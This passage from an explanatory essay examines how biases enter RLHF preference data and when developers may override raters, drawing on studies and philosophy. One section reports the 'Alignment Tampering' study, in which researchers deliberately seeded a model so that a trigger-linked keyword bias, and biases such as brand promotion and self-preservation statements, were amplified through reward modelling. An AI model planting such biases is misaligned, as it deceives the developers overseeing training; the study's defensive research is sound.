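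Whether the votes are biased depends on what the visitors were judging. LMArena visitors vote for the response they think is better, and a refusal is no use to someone who wanted a lurid story. One example is a request for a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. Some developers would be happy for a model to write this. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF consists of attempts to provoke a model into harmful responses, and the raters picked the less harmful response. The two groups may have had similar values but answered different questions, as Röttger and colleagues' raters did when their instructions changed. Either way, LMArena votes are a poor guide to when a model should refuse.

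Conflicts between preference datasets matter because developers often pool several to train one model. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose a dozen general features and had GPT-5 mini mark them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on LMArena and on Reddit, where the "raters" are users who upvote comments, but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's visitors strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's raters penalized that tone more than any other feature in the comparison. A reward model trained on the pooled data could learn an average that matches neither group's preferences.

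Some effects are harder to judge from the table alone. The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF might be reasonable if the uncertain responses failed to answer easy questions. But a reward model could learn to penalise all uncertainty, even when it is warranted. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on HH-RLHF made models overconfident.

### Asking a language model for the rules

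*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) has a language model propose the rules instead of using numerical features. The method derives a constitution from existing preferences, the reverse of how Anthropic uses its constitution to generate them.

A language model reads one pair of responses at a time, along with the rater's choice, and suggests rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many suggestions repeat each other, so a program groups similar ones and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to every pair and records whether it favours the first response, favours the second or doesn't apply. The researchers rank each rule by the number of choices it predicts correctly minus the number it predicts incorrectly, and the top few rules become the constitution.

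Findeis and colleagues test a constitution by giving it to a language model and counting how many of the raters' choices the model reproduces on new pairs. In one experiment, they reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons labelled by people. The model agreed with 34% of the reversed choices without a constitution. When given one derived from half of the data, it agreed with 61% of the reversed choices in the other half. On a smaller sample with the original labels, constitutions did not really improve agreement, because the models already shared most of the raters' preferences. The test is therefore least informative on ordinary data, where a model could do well even if the constitution were wrong.

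To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 rules from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. Where it applied, a rule favouring numbered lists matched 73% of the choices in AlpacaEval, 72% in PRISM and 62% on LMArena. A rule favouring the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% on LMArena and 58% in PRISM, but only 52% in AlpacaEval. These figures don't control for length, so part of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for long responses. The second rule is also worded as a criticism, but raters who chose the longer response may have thought it was more complete, and the same percentage would then support a much more favourable description.

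The two methods give consistent results on one point. A rule favouring neutrality over information matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM and 41% on LMArena, which fits the features that Movva and colleagues found in the two datasets.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method directly with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten results of each on five datasets. When they controlled for length and the other features, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the raters' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 rules from Inverse Constitutional AI. Its ten rules for LMArena included neither the preference for unsafe responses nor the one for headings and lists. It did better than their method on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its rules but only four of their features remained significant in a regression that included both sets.

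The people who ran this comparison developed one of the two methods. Looking only at the top ten also disadvantages a method that ranks rules by how many choices they explain, because broad rules such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics" rank above narrower ones. In their wider search, Findeis and colleagues did find the preference for lists on LMArena. A developer looking for problems could reasonably run both methods and read well past the top ten.

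### What a short list leaves out

A list of features can show no bias because the data has none or because the list misses most of what influenced the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues measured how much their features capture by comparing them with a reward model trained on the same choices. They scored both by AUC, which here is the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair in which response A won above a random pair in which response B won, with guessing scoring 0.5. Averaged over five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

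That average covers a wide range. On LMArena the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features captured 93% of the improvement. On HH-RLHF the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, or only 30%. Most of what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF is therefore missing from the list, and a developer who found nothing alarming in the list would have learned fairly little. One likely reason is that the features describe responses without their prompts, and "I don't know" can be a good response to one question and a lazy one to another. Adding information about how each response relates to its prompt improved predictions from the full embeddings on HH-RLHF, but only from 0.647 to 0.674.

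Rare biases are also easy to miss. An autoencoder with 32 features will tend to capture common differences, and Inverse Constitutional AI by default discards any rule that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. If 2% of the pairs contained a response in African American English and raters marked it down every time, neither method would be likely to reveal the bias. Findeis and colleagues saw no direct evidence of social or cultural biases in their constitutions, but they warn readers not to conclude that the datasets have none. To find a rare bias, a developer would do better to test the trained reward model with counterfactual pairs.

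A slower alternative is to read the pairs. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three members of the research group relabelled 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The original raters had to pick a winner, but the reviewers could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". By majority vote, the reviewers preferred the response the original raters had rejected in 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%.

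The review does not show that a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. With only 160 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. The reviewers were three more raters, all from one laboratory, who used their own sense of what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46. Raters in this dataset often disagree with each other, so a new panel would contradict many of the labels even if nobody had made a mistake.

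The reviewers' notes are more useful than the main figure because they suggest why labels are unreliable. Yeh and colleagues sorted the causes into six types and counted each type in two groups of pairs.

| Cause | Pairs on which reviewers disagreed | Pairs they called "both bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original rater | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question with too little context | 28% | 0% |
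| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 4% | 36% |

The 2% in the top row doesn't measure the rate of careless labelling, because the table covers only pairs the three reviewers disagreed about. All three would spot a clear mistake, so it would rarely be among those pairs. It would be among the 25% where they preferred the rejected response, which the table leaves out. In one clear mistake, a user said that board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other suggestions, and the original rater chose a response that went on about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

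Some of the patterns that the feature method finds arise because raters use different criteria. In one pair, a user wants a program that reads e-books aloud. One response asks about the user's budget, and the other recommends software but stops mid-sentence. Raters who value precision can favour the first, while those who value speed can favour the second. Across HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raises the win rate by 7 points. Most raters could share a slight preference for direct advice, or two groups could have strong opposing preferences that partly cancel out.

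The "both bad" pairs have a different problem. In one, a user planning to burgle a neighbour's house asks whether to go late at night. Both responses offer practical advice, and the original rater had to choose one. The choice might reflect only a slightly more cautious tone, but training then raises the score of one set of burglary tips over the other. The rater wasn't offered a refusal, so this pair can't show that they would have preferred one.

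### When the responses on offer create the pattern

The responses that raters choose between can also produce a pattern across a dataset that looks like prejudice among the raters.

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points of win rate. Movva and colleagues do not think the raters were hostile to environmental concerns, though a developer who saw only that figure might conclude that they were. They point partly to the 75% of raters who described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, but mainly to the content of the pairs. One user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response says that sustainability should be at the forefront and suggests renting or thrift shopping. Another asks how a beginner can build a website and is first told about the environmental impact of being online. Most people would probably mark these responses down,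 even if they care a great deal about the climate.

The way the dataset was built probably contributed. A model that has to write four responses with different values will sometimes include one that is irrelevant to the prompt. The raters then judged sustainability mostly where it was out of place.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The 75% figure counts centrists with the left, and the size of the penalty varied with raters' politics and country, so their attitudes may account for part of it. The explanation also fits some examples less well than others. In one, the user asks what is driving the growth of remote work, and the losing response, environmental concerns, is on topic, but raters may have found the winning answer, personal wellbeing, more convincing. A developer could test the explanation by running the regression separately on prompts where the environment is clearly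 relevant, such as a question about cutting household emissions. Irrelevance would be the likely cause if the penalty disappeared there, but if it persisted, the developer would need to look more closely at raters' attitudes.

Either way, the data can do harm. A reward model may learn to penalize responses for mentioning sustainability, including responses to the question about household emissions. The raters never expressed that preference, and controlling for length does not prevent the error.

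Conversely, an undesirable trait can win because it appears in better responses. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either good responses that mentioned "AI", relevant or not, or poor responses that didn't. The model wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked each set by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the top response became the chosen one and the bottom response the rejected one.

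In 41.21% of the pairs, only the chosen response mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected response did. When people did the ranking in a follow-up survey, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. But when Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs with similar content, it chose the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time, although anyone who searched this dataset for patterns would conclude that raters strongly prefer responses that mention AI.

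A reward model can predict raters' choices accurately and still be wrong about what they value. Suppose raters add 2 points to a response's score for good writing and subtract 0.5 for a needless mention of AI. A well-written response that mentions AI then leads a poorly written one that doesn't by 1.5 points, and wins about 82% of the time. If every pair in the dataset has this form, a reward model with the raters' true weights predicts that 82%, but so does one that gives nothing for good writing and 1.5 points for mentioning AI. More raters wouldn't help tell the two models apart, because they would still choose the better response. The developer could tell them apart with a pair of equally good responses, only one of which mentions AI. Raters with these weights would choose the one without the mention about 62% of the time, but the second model predicts about 18%.

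The fault lies in the comparisons, because the raters applied the right standard to each pair and reached the right answer. Replacing them or rewriting their instructions would leave the pattern in place. The bias first appears in the reward model. Hahm and colleagues' reward model, trained on the data, scored the version with the keyword higher in 76.9% of new, otherwise similar pairs. After further training against that reward model, the language model mentioned AI in nearly every response, up from 19%.

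The bias grew because responses with the keyword were better. When they were only slightly better than the others, picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised the share that mentioned AI from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds were equally good, the share didn't rise. The same method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of brands such as Tesla and Coca-Cola, and statements about self-preservation.

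Using an unbiased reward model did not prevent the bias. Hahm and colleagues tested four from other developers, all of which gave higher scores to responses without the keyword when the content was similar. Selecting the highest-scoring responses still increased mentions of AI, because the responses that mentioned it were better. Two reward-model designs meant to resist irrelevant signals slowed the growth of the bias, but they also lost much of the improvement in quality.

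These results come from a model built to misbehave, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces anything similar. The effect was much weaker in ordinary models without such a link between quality and the keyword. Training against a reward model built on the tampered data raised mentions of AI from 10% to 21% in one of them and from 11% to 15% in another. But the sustainability example suggests that real datasets do contain accidental links between a topic and response quality, and a few may be enough to increase bias. When the researchers mixed pairs in which only the preferred response mentioned AI into ordinary HH-RLHF data, the bias grew once those pairs made up 5% of the total.

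Detecting the problem is difficult without access to the model that wrote the responses. Hahm and colleagues sample 512 responses to a prompt and check whether they fall into two clusters, one with higher rewards than the other. The test detected the trigger phrase, but its false positive rate was 56%, which is too high for routine use. A developer with only the finished dataset can still read a sample of pairs for each feature that predicts winning, where only one response has the feature. If that response is usually also clearer or more accurate, the developer can't tell from the choices what raters think of the feature itself. The developer then needs to collect judgments on new pairs that match in quality but differ in the feature.

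## Why choices alone cannot separate bias from values

Matched pairs can show that a feature such as dialect affects raters' choices, but not whether that influence is a bias. Two raters who favour replies in standard English could make the same choice on every pair, even if one thinks a chatbot should write that way and the other is acting on a prejudice he would disown if someone pointed it out.

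### Three explanations for the same choices

The problem is a general one, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what a person does and tries to infer what the person wants. They represent the person with two unknowns. The reward function R scores each possible action by how much the person values it. The planner p is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including skill, habit and bias. If π is what the person does in every situation, then

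p(R) = π.

The program has to work out p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already has π exactly, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help. Even then, many different pairs of p and R fit π. The table gives three for a rater who always chooses the standard-English reply.

| Explanation | Values (R) | Planner (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for choosing the standard-English reply, 0 for choosing the other | Takes the action with the highest value |
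| Anti-rational | -1 for choosing the standard-English reply, 0 for choosing the other | Takes the action with the lowest value |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Chooses the standard-English reply whatever R is |

The planner in the bottom row ignores R, so it would produce the same choices whatever the values were. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any set of values.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the anti-rational explanation, though few people would take it seriously, is no more complex than the rational one, at least when the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each explanation in the table is the behaviour plus a short instruction, so in any reasonable programming language all three are close to the shortest possible. A realistic explanation, with ordinary human values and biases, also has a reversed version that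 produces the same behaviour. Let -p be the planner that treats every value as its opposite, so that -p(R) = p(-R). Then -p(-R) = p(R) = π, and the reversed version is longer by little more than two minus signs.

They also argue that the realistic explanation is longer than the three in the table, because it has to include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate and why the shift is smaller for wine. This is a conjecture, but the result about the reversed twin doesn't depend on it.

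The theorem means that a developer's grounds for rejecting the reversed explanation must come from outside the choices, though it doesn't make that explanation likely or stop the developer from predicting choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call these grounds normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people tend to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People routinely judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal ones, with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

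Most developers already rely on such an assumption, because it is built into the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose raters choose the standard-English reply 62% of the time, which gives log-odds of ln(62/38), or 0.49. Let v be the part that reflects how much more they value that reply, and h the part that comes from influences they wouldn't count as reasons, so v + h = 0.49. Training a standard reward model in effect sets h to zero, so all 0.49 counts as value. But the choices fit equally well if v is 0 and h is 0.49, or if raters slightly prefer the other reply (v = -0.49) and a strong habit (h = 0.98) outweighs that preference.

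### Holding clarity equal

A developer can make progress by testing one possible reason at a time. Suppose the 62% comes from pairs in which both replies give the same advice, one in standard English and the other machine-translated into African American English (AAE). Some of the translations are hard to follow. The developer has AAE speakers rewrite them until a panel of readers finds both versions equally clear, then shows the new pairs to other raters drawn at random from the same pool. These raters choose the standard-English reply 52% of the time.

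The log-odds have fallen from 0.49 to 0.08. On this hypothetical evidence, clarity explains about 84% of the original effect, though that figure depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the panel judges clarity soundly. Panelists who don't know African American English (AAE) may find it unclear for the same reason the raters did, and the rewriting would then continue until little AAE was left. The fall to 52% would then show only that raters treat two standard-English replies alike. A panel of people who will use the chatbot, including AAE speakers, would be a better check because the reply has to be clear to them.

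The rewriting must also not change tone, accuracy or length, and raters must weigh clarity equally in both dialects. If they forgive unclear standard English but not unclear AAE, some of the 0.41 is a dialect penalty that applies only to unclear text. The developer could check for this by including some unclear standard-English replies.

An average can also hide large effects. If half the raters choose the standard-English reply 72% of the time and the other half choose it 32% of the time, the overall rate is 52%, even though dialect strongly affects both groups. With 1,000 independent judgments, the margin of error is about 3 points, so a rate of 52% would be compatible with no remaining effect.

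If the remaining 0.08 is real, it still matters, because training with a β of 0.1 could turn the 52% into 69%. But it isn't necessarily prejudice. Raters might expect software to sound formal, or believe that users prefer it. The 0.41 isn't automatically legitimate either, since clarity shouldn't have counted if the instructions asked only about accuracy.

### Asking again, with more information

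The easiest way to get more evidence is to show raters the same pair twice, some weeks apart. If 62% always choose the standard-English reply and 38% always choose the African American English one, nobody's answer changes. If every rater independently has a 62% chance of choosing the standard-English reply each time, about 47% (2 × 0.62 × 0.38) give a different answer the second time. In both cases, the overall vote is about 62% for the standard-English reply.

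Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used estimates of how consistent raters are with themselves to separate stable opinions from noise. They then scored existing classifiers against the stable opinions of individual raters. In toxic comment detection, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73. Much of the disagreement was apparently stable, because if it had mostly been slips, removing them should have left opinions close to the majority label and the AUC would have stayed high.

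Asking raters the same question twice can identify noise in their answers, but it can't show that a stable opinion is a considered value, because a prejudiced rater can be perfectly consistent. Repetition also misses some of the noise. A rater who remembers her first answer will look more certain than she is, and one who is exhausted both times may make the same mistake twice.

Giving raters information they lacked can show whether a stable disagreement comes from misunderstanding or from something else. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) distinguish uncertainty caused by too little context from disagreement caused by different perspectives or an underspecified task. They warn that a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Some variation needs no remedy because, as *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) points out, several answers can be correct.

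In the dialect example, the developer could explain unfamiliar grammar to a random half of the raters. In AAE, "she be working" means she works regularly, so a rater who read it as "she is working now" may have thought the reply was wrong. If the rater's choice changes after the explanation, as many judgments did when workers learned a tweet's likely dialect, the original choice poorly reflected the rater's view of the reply.

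Raters can also inform each other. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, by Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, cites earlier work in which letting workers exchange reasons produced more accurate answers than merely combining their votes. But answers can only be more accurate if a correct one exists. When raters discuss how a chatbot should sound, agreement may only mean that the most confident person prevailed.

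### Fast choices and considered ones

A well-informed rater can still make choices she wouldn't defend. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, and so used to buy only small bags. Because the Doritos disappear quickly, the pantry orders larger and larger bags. It predicts the owner's behaviour correctly while acting against the owner's wishes.

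Kleinberg and colleagues call any task of this kind an inversion problem, because the developer must work backwards from behaviour to a mental state that nobody recorded. More data improves predictions of behaviour but doesn't solve the inversion problem. In an example closer to preference rating, developers use radiologists' diagnoses to train programs to read X-rays. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that predicts their diagnoses will reproduce the late-shift errors, and as far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't record how long each radiologist had been working.

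*Whose?*, a Stanford textbook chapter on learning from preferences, expresses the point as P(B | M, C) ≠ P(B | M). Behaviour B depends on context C, such as fatigue or time pressure, as well as on mental state M. If a developer changes only the context and the choices change, the difference must come from the context, not from prior differences in raters' values.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, varied time pressure in this way. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a series of recommendations. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender, so the names gave no information about the films. Some participants had 5 minutes, were warned that this wasn't much time, and saw a clock that counted in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

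Unrushed participants chose a film 0.9 percentage points more often when the recommender shared their race or gender, and rushed participants chose it 3.0 points more often. (These figures come from the paper's regression table; its text gives 1.4 and 3.1.) The increase of 2.1 points has a standard error of 1.0, so it is only just statistically significant. It did not reappear in a second experiment with 753 white men, where the gap was 0.8 points for unrushed participants and 0.5 for rushed ones. The margin of error on the difference between those two gaps is about 2.4 points, so the second experiment does not rule out an effect almost as large as the first.

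Agan and colleagues then used these choices to train programs to rank films. The table shows how many places higher, on average, the programs ranked recommendations from a participant's own group.

| Experiment | Trained on unrushed choices | Trained on rushed choices |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Second | 1.9 | 3.3 |

They explain that a program averages away much of the variation between individual choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect. This could explain why some bias appeared in the second experiment, but it explains less well why the rushed choices produced more of it, since those choices were no more biased to begin with. Each program learned from a single set of choices, so a chance pattern in that set would affect all of that program's rankings.

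Agan and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments*, registered a larger test with 3,200 white men, half in a version that gives the rushed group only one minute. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, contains no results. It lists 2.1 points as the smallest effect the design can reliably detect. That equals the original estimate, so the test could easily miss a smaller effect.

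Their study of Facebook is larger but harder to interpret. They asked 662 American users how much they wanted to see each post in their News Feed, which learns largely from quick reactions. Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.2 places higher than other posts the user wanted to see just as much. The users' own ratings showed no such preference. Among 200 users in India, posts by friends of the same religion had a similar advantage. Agan and colleagues found no detectable bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, which users said they considered more carefully than posts. But the two systems differ in other ways. Users may also have given polite ratings, although none of the 50 asked guessed that the study concerned race.

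Haste is therefore a plausible source of bias in preference data, but the evidence is mixed, and none of these participants were rating chatbot responses. A developer could test for this bias directly by giving some raters a time limit and letting others take as long as they want.

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that quick judgments can be better than deliberate ones when people have practised in a predictable setting. An experienced teacher may notice at once that a reply is condescending, then talk herself out of that judgment when she has to give a reason. For convenience, Agan and colleagues call people's slower decisions their "preferences", but they add that nobody can know for certain what someone's true preferences are.

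### Asking raters what should count

The most direct evidence comes from asking raters whether they endorse what influenced their choices. A developer might tell a rater that she chose the standard-English reply in 40 of 50 pairs where both replies were equally clear, and ask whether dialect should count. If she says no, her choices conflict with her own standard. If she says yes and explains that users need to trust the reply, she may hold a value the developer doesn't share.

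Asking her whether dialect did influence her would reveal little, because people are poor at recognising their own biases. Asking whether it should influence her avoids that problem, but she may still give the answer she thinks the developer wants. Her answer is also a form of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. It counts as evidence only if people's statements about their values are usually sincere and roughly correct.

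A deeper objection is that slowing raters down, informing them and questioning them may give them new values instead of uncovering the ones they had. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people report different values when researchers ask the same questions in a different order. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky asked participants which answer to a well-known puzzle about risky choices was rational, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one answer. A developer who tries to help raters reflect could therefore lead them to the developer's opinion and then report it as the raters'.

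Reflection can change people, as the objection says, but a quick choice also depends on the order of the questions and the time available, so leaving raters alone doesn't preserve an untouched set of values. The kind of change also matters. The rater who learned what "she be working" means changed her mind about what the reply said, but her idea of a good reply may have stayed the same. Someone who changes his mind after hearing a speech about linguistic justice may well have acquired a new value.

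Developers can test whether a judgment reflects a bias or a value. They can ask raters in advance what would make them reconsider, then show them only that. They can also reverse the order of the questions, or give some raters the best argument for one side and others the best argument for the opposite side. A judgment that stays the same across these tests is more likely to reflect a value than one that changes with the latest argument. If a rater's answer keeps changing, she may have no settled view, and a developer who picks one of her answers is making the decision for her.

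Even a stable judgment has authority only if people's considered views should outrank their first reactions. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) adopt that standard in *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, where they define reflective equilibrium as what people would choose if they applied their most considered judgment to all the information available at the time. The standard is attractive because it allows for people to make mistakes and to want different things. But Armstrong and Mindermann count reflective equilibrium among the proposals that philosophers still dispute and haven't fully defined. It is also itself a view about which judgments ought to count.

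### Premises that most people could accept

Calling an influence a bias always requires a premise about what should count, though sometimes the premise is so obvious that nobody notices it. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a robot baseball umpire trained on human umpires' calls. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call a shorter, wider oval, and the robot would learn the oval. The oval counts as an error because everyone involved accepts the rule book's definition.

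Raters and developers who disagree about much else could probably accept these premises:

- A choice shouldn't depend on something that has no bearing on the response, such as which side of the screen it appears on.
- When a rater misunderstood a response, her judgment after the misunderstanding is cleared up should replace the earlier one.
- When a rater says, without pressure, that a feature shouldn't count, its influence on her choices is an error by her own standard.
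- A rater who agreed to apply a written rule should apply it for that task, even if she would have written a different one.

None of these premises follows from the choices themselves, but each requires a rater to accept only the facts, her own stated standard or a task she agreed to do. With them, a developer can call the remaining effect of dialect a bias in raters who disown it or who had agreed to ignore dialect. The premises don't settle what to do about raters who understand both replies, take their time and still think a chatbot should speak standard English. To call that view a bias, a developer needs a stronger premise, such as "no dialect deserves a lower score than another", and has to defend it on moral grounds.

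## When a developer may override raters

A developer who has shown that dialect or haste affected raters' choices still needs a reason to override them. That reason must depend partly on why the developer collected the judgments. A company that hires people to report what offends them has no grounds to object when they do, even if it finds their reactions silly. The content of the judgments also matters, because some wishes, such as the wish to see a group humiliated, may deserve no weight even when sincere and common.

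### What the raters were there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every response. In the second, evidence, raters provide information that developers lack, about the world or about what a community thinks. In the third, authority, raters decide on the public's behalf, and their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct.

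| Role | A question that suits it | Whom to choose | When the developer may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response best fits company policy? | People who judge as the developer would | Whenever it disagrees |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | People with relevant knowledge | When it has better evidence |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | When it has better evidence of what the community thinks |
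| Authority | As a representative of the community, how would you weigh helpfulness against harm? | A random, representative group | Only within limits it set beforehand |

Coyne says outright that developers who use raters as an extension have no reason not to overrule them. The other entries in the last column are inferences from his account.

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT. By his account, OpenAI chose raters using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its researchers, and it also graded candidates' sample answers to sensitive prompts. This is a sensible way to hire people to stand in for researchers, and OpenAI can correct them as an editor would correct a proofreader who misapplied the house style. But it couldn't cite their ratings as independent support for its views, because it had selected people who shared those views. Coyne also notices an inconsistency. OpenAI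 asked candidates how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups, which suggests it hoped they would know things its researchers didn't.

When raters supply evidence, a developer should weigh their judgments against whatever else it knows. Suppose the question is whether a stated dose of a medicine is safe, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each rater is right 60% of the time, and the developer's pharmacist is right 90% of the time. If everyone's errors are independent, each vote shifts the log-odds by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the pharmacist's opinion shifts them by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. That is more than a five-vote lead but less than a six-vote lead, so if the pharmacist disagrees with the majority, the developer should override a 7-2 vote and accept an 8-2 vote. If the raters all got the dose from the same mistaken website, their errors aren't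 independent, and even a large majority may be weak evidence.

Better evidence of what a community thinks would be, for example, a larger or more representative survey. A developer's dislike of the answer is not evidence about whether it is accurate.

Authority is harder for raters to acquire, since being hired to compare responses doesn't confer it. Coyne thinks a group of raters can have some authority if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to accept their decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature. He answers the objection that employees can't bind their employer by noting that governments set up independent agencies and then submit to their supervision. The group's verdict must still be a reasonable view of, say, harmfulness, and the developer can state further limits in advance, such as that no vote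 can permit instructions for making nerve gas. If the developer invents a limit after seeing the vote, it never gave the raters authority.

Coyne objects to developers who present raters as representatives and then remove the ones who disagree with each other or with the developer. For example, if 30 of 100 representative raters object to a certain kind of joke, and the developer drops anyone who often departs from its own labels, it might remove 25 of the 30 and nobody else. Then 70 of the remaining 75 would accept the joke, and the developer could announce that 93% of a representative panel approved it. Coyne calls this kind of false description misattribution, and warns that it can make a company seem to share responsibility for harm while it keeps most of the control. His objection doesn't apply to removing people who click at random, provided that a careful dissenter would pass the attention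 test.

The right role for raters depends on the question. Coyne recommends treating them as evidence when there is a standard to meet, whether it is independent of anyone's opinion, as with a dose, or made up of a community's views, as he thinks it is for offensiveness. Where no standard settles the matter and reasonable people keep disagreeing, he thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate. He favours extension for tone of voice, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, and authority for politically controversial subjects. A developer would therefore need separate ratings for separate qualities, which costs more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts. His scheme also assumes that the developer can tell which kind of question it is asking, but people who disagree about offensive language often disagree about which kind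 of question that is.

### Malice and mistakes

Even an accurate report of what people want can be a poor reason to give it to them. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In one society, the government takes money from a rich person and gives it to a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Sen stipulates that each person is as well off in the first society as in the second. Anyone who judges societies only by how well off people are must call the two equally good. Reward scores similarly ignore people's reasons for their preferences.

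Several philosophers and economists have proposed tests for which preferences should be left out. These tests were designed for wants, so they apply most directly when raters say which response they prefer. They apply less directly when a rater reports that most people would find a joke offensive, because she may be stating something she believes but wishes were not true.

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought that society should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he argued that people's preferences matter morally because we owe people goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of spite. Spiteful people still belong to the moral community, but their hostile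 preferences don't count. On this view, a developer may discount a rater's vote for a response if the rater liked it because it degraded an ethnic group.

Excluding preferences that come from resentment may go too far, because resentment is sometimes a fair reaction to mistreatment. It seems wrong to discard the rating of a tenant who enjoys a savage limerick about a negligent landlord. Harsanyi admitted that he had no general account of which interests are legitimate, and wrote that a satisfactory one would be a major step forward. A developer can still act on clear cases without such an account, as courts convict people of cruelty without a complete theory of it. But preference data doesn't record motives, so the developer would need some sign of malice, such as raters who enjoy a joke about one group and reject the same joke about another.

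Harsanyi also wanted to correct preferences for mistakes. He distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind to choose. He thought society should satisfy people's true preferences. He also held that a person's own preferences must be the final test of what is good for that person, so the correction has to appeal to something the person already wants at a deeper level.

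Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, replied to a later essay in which Harsanyi made the same distinction. Regan doesn't dispute simple cases. If Jones wants to go to Chicago to see Brown, but Brown has moved to Los Angeles, Jones is mistaken about how to get what he wants. Regan objects to correcting people's desires for things they want for their own sake. Suppose someone longs to be an artist only because of a childhood misunderstanding about how to please her parents, and would lose the desire after therapy. Regan asks what good it does her to satisfy preferences that she would have after therapy but doesn't have now. One answer is that she would be happier. But the new preferences might be harder to satisfy, and this answer makes happiness the goal instead of satisfying preferences.

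Most corrections developers need are like Jones's trip. A rater who misreads "she be working" and marks the reply as inaccurate wants to reward accurate replies, and explaining the grammar helps her do it. Regan's objection is much stronger against a developer who claims that raters would abandon their religious or political values if they thought harder. That developer may be right about the values, but can't claim to be following the raters' preferences.

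### Preferences about how other people live

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in a 1976 essay on racial preferences in university admissions for The New York Review of Books. He wanted to explain why a Texas law school had been wrong to reject a Black applicant named Sweatt in 1945. Dworkin imagined unprejudiced admissions officers who calculate that Texas needs more white lawyers and has no use for Black ones, because law firms that hired them would lose their clients. He wanted to show why this calculation would have been unfair even if it was accurate.

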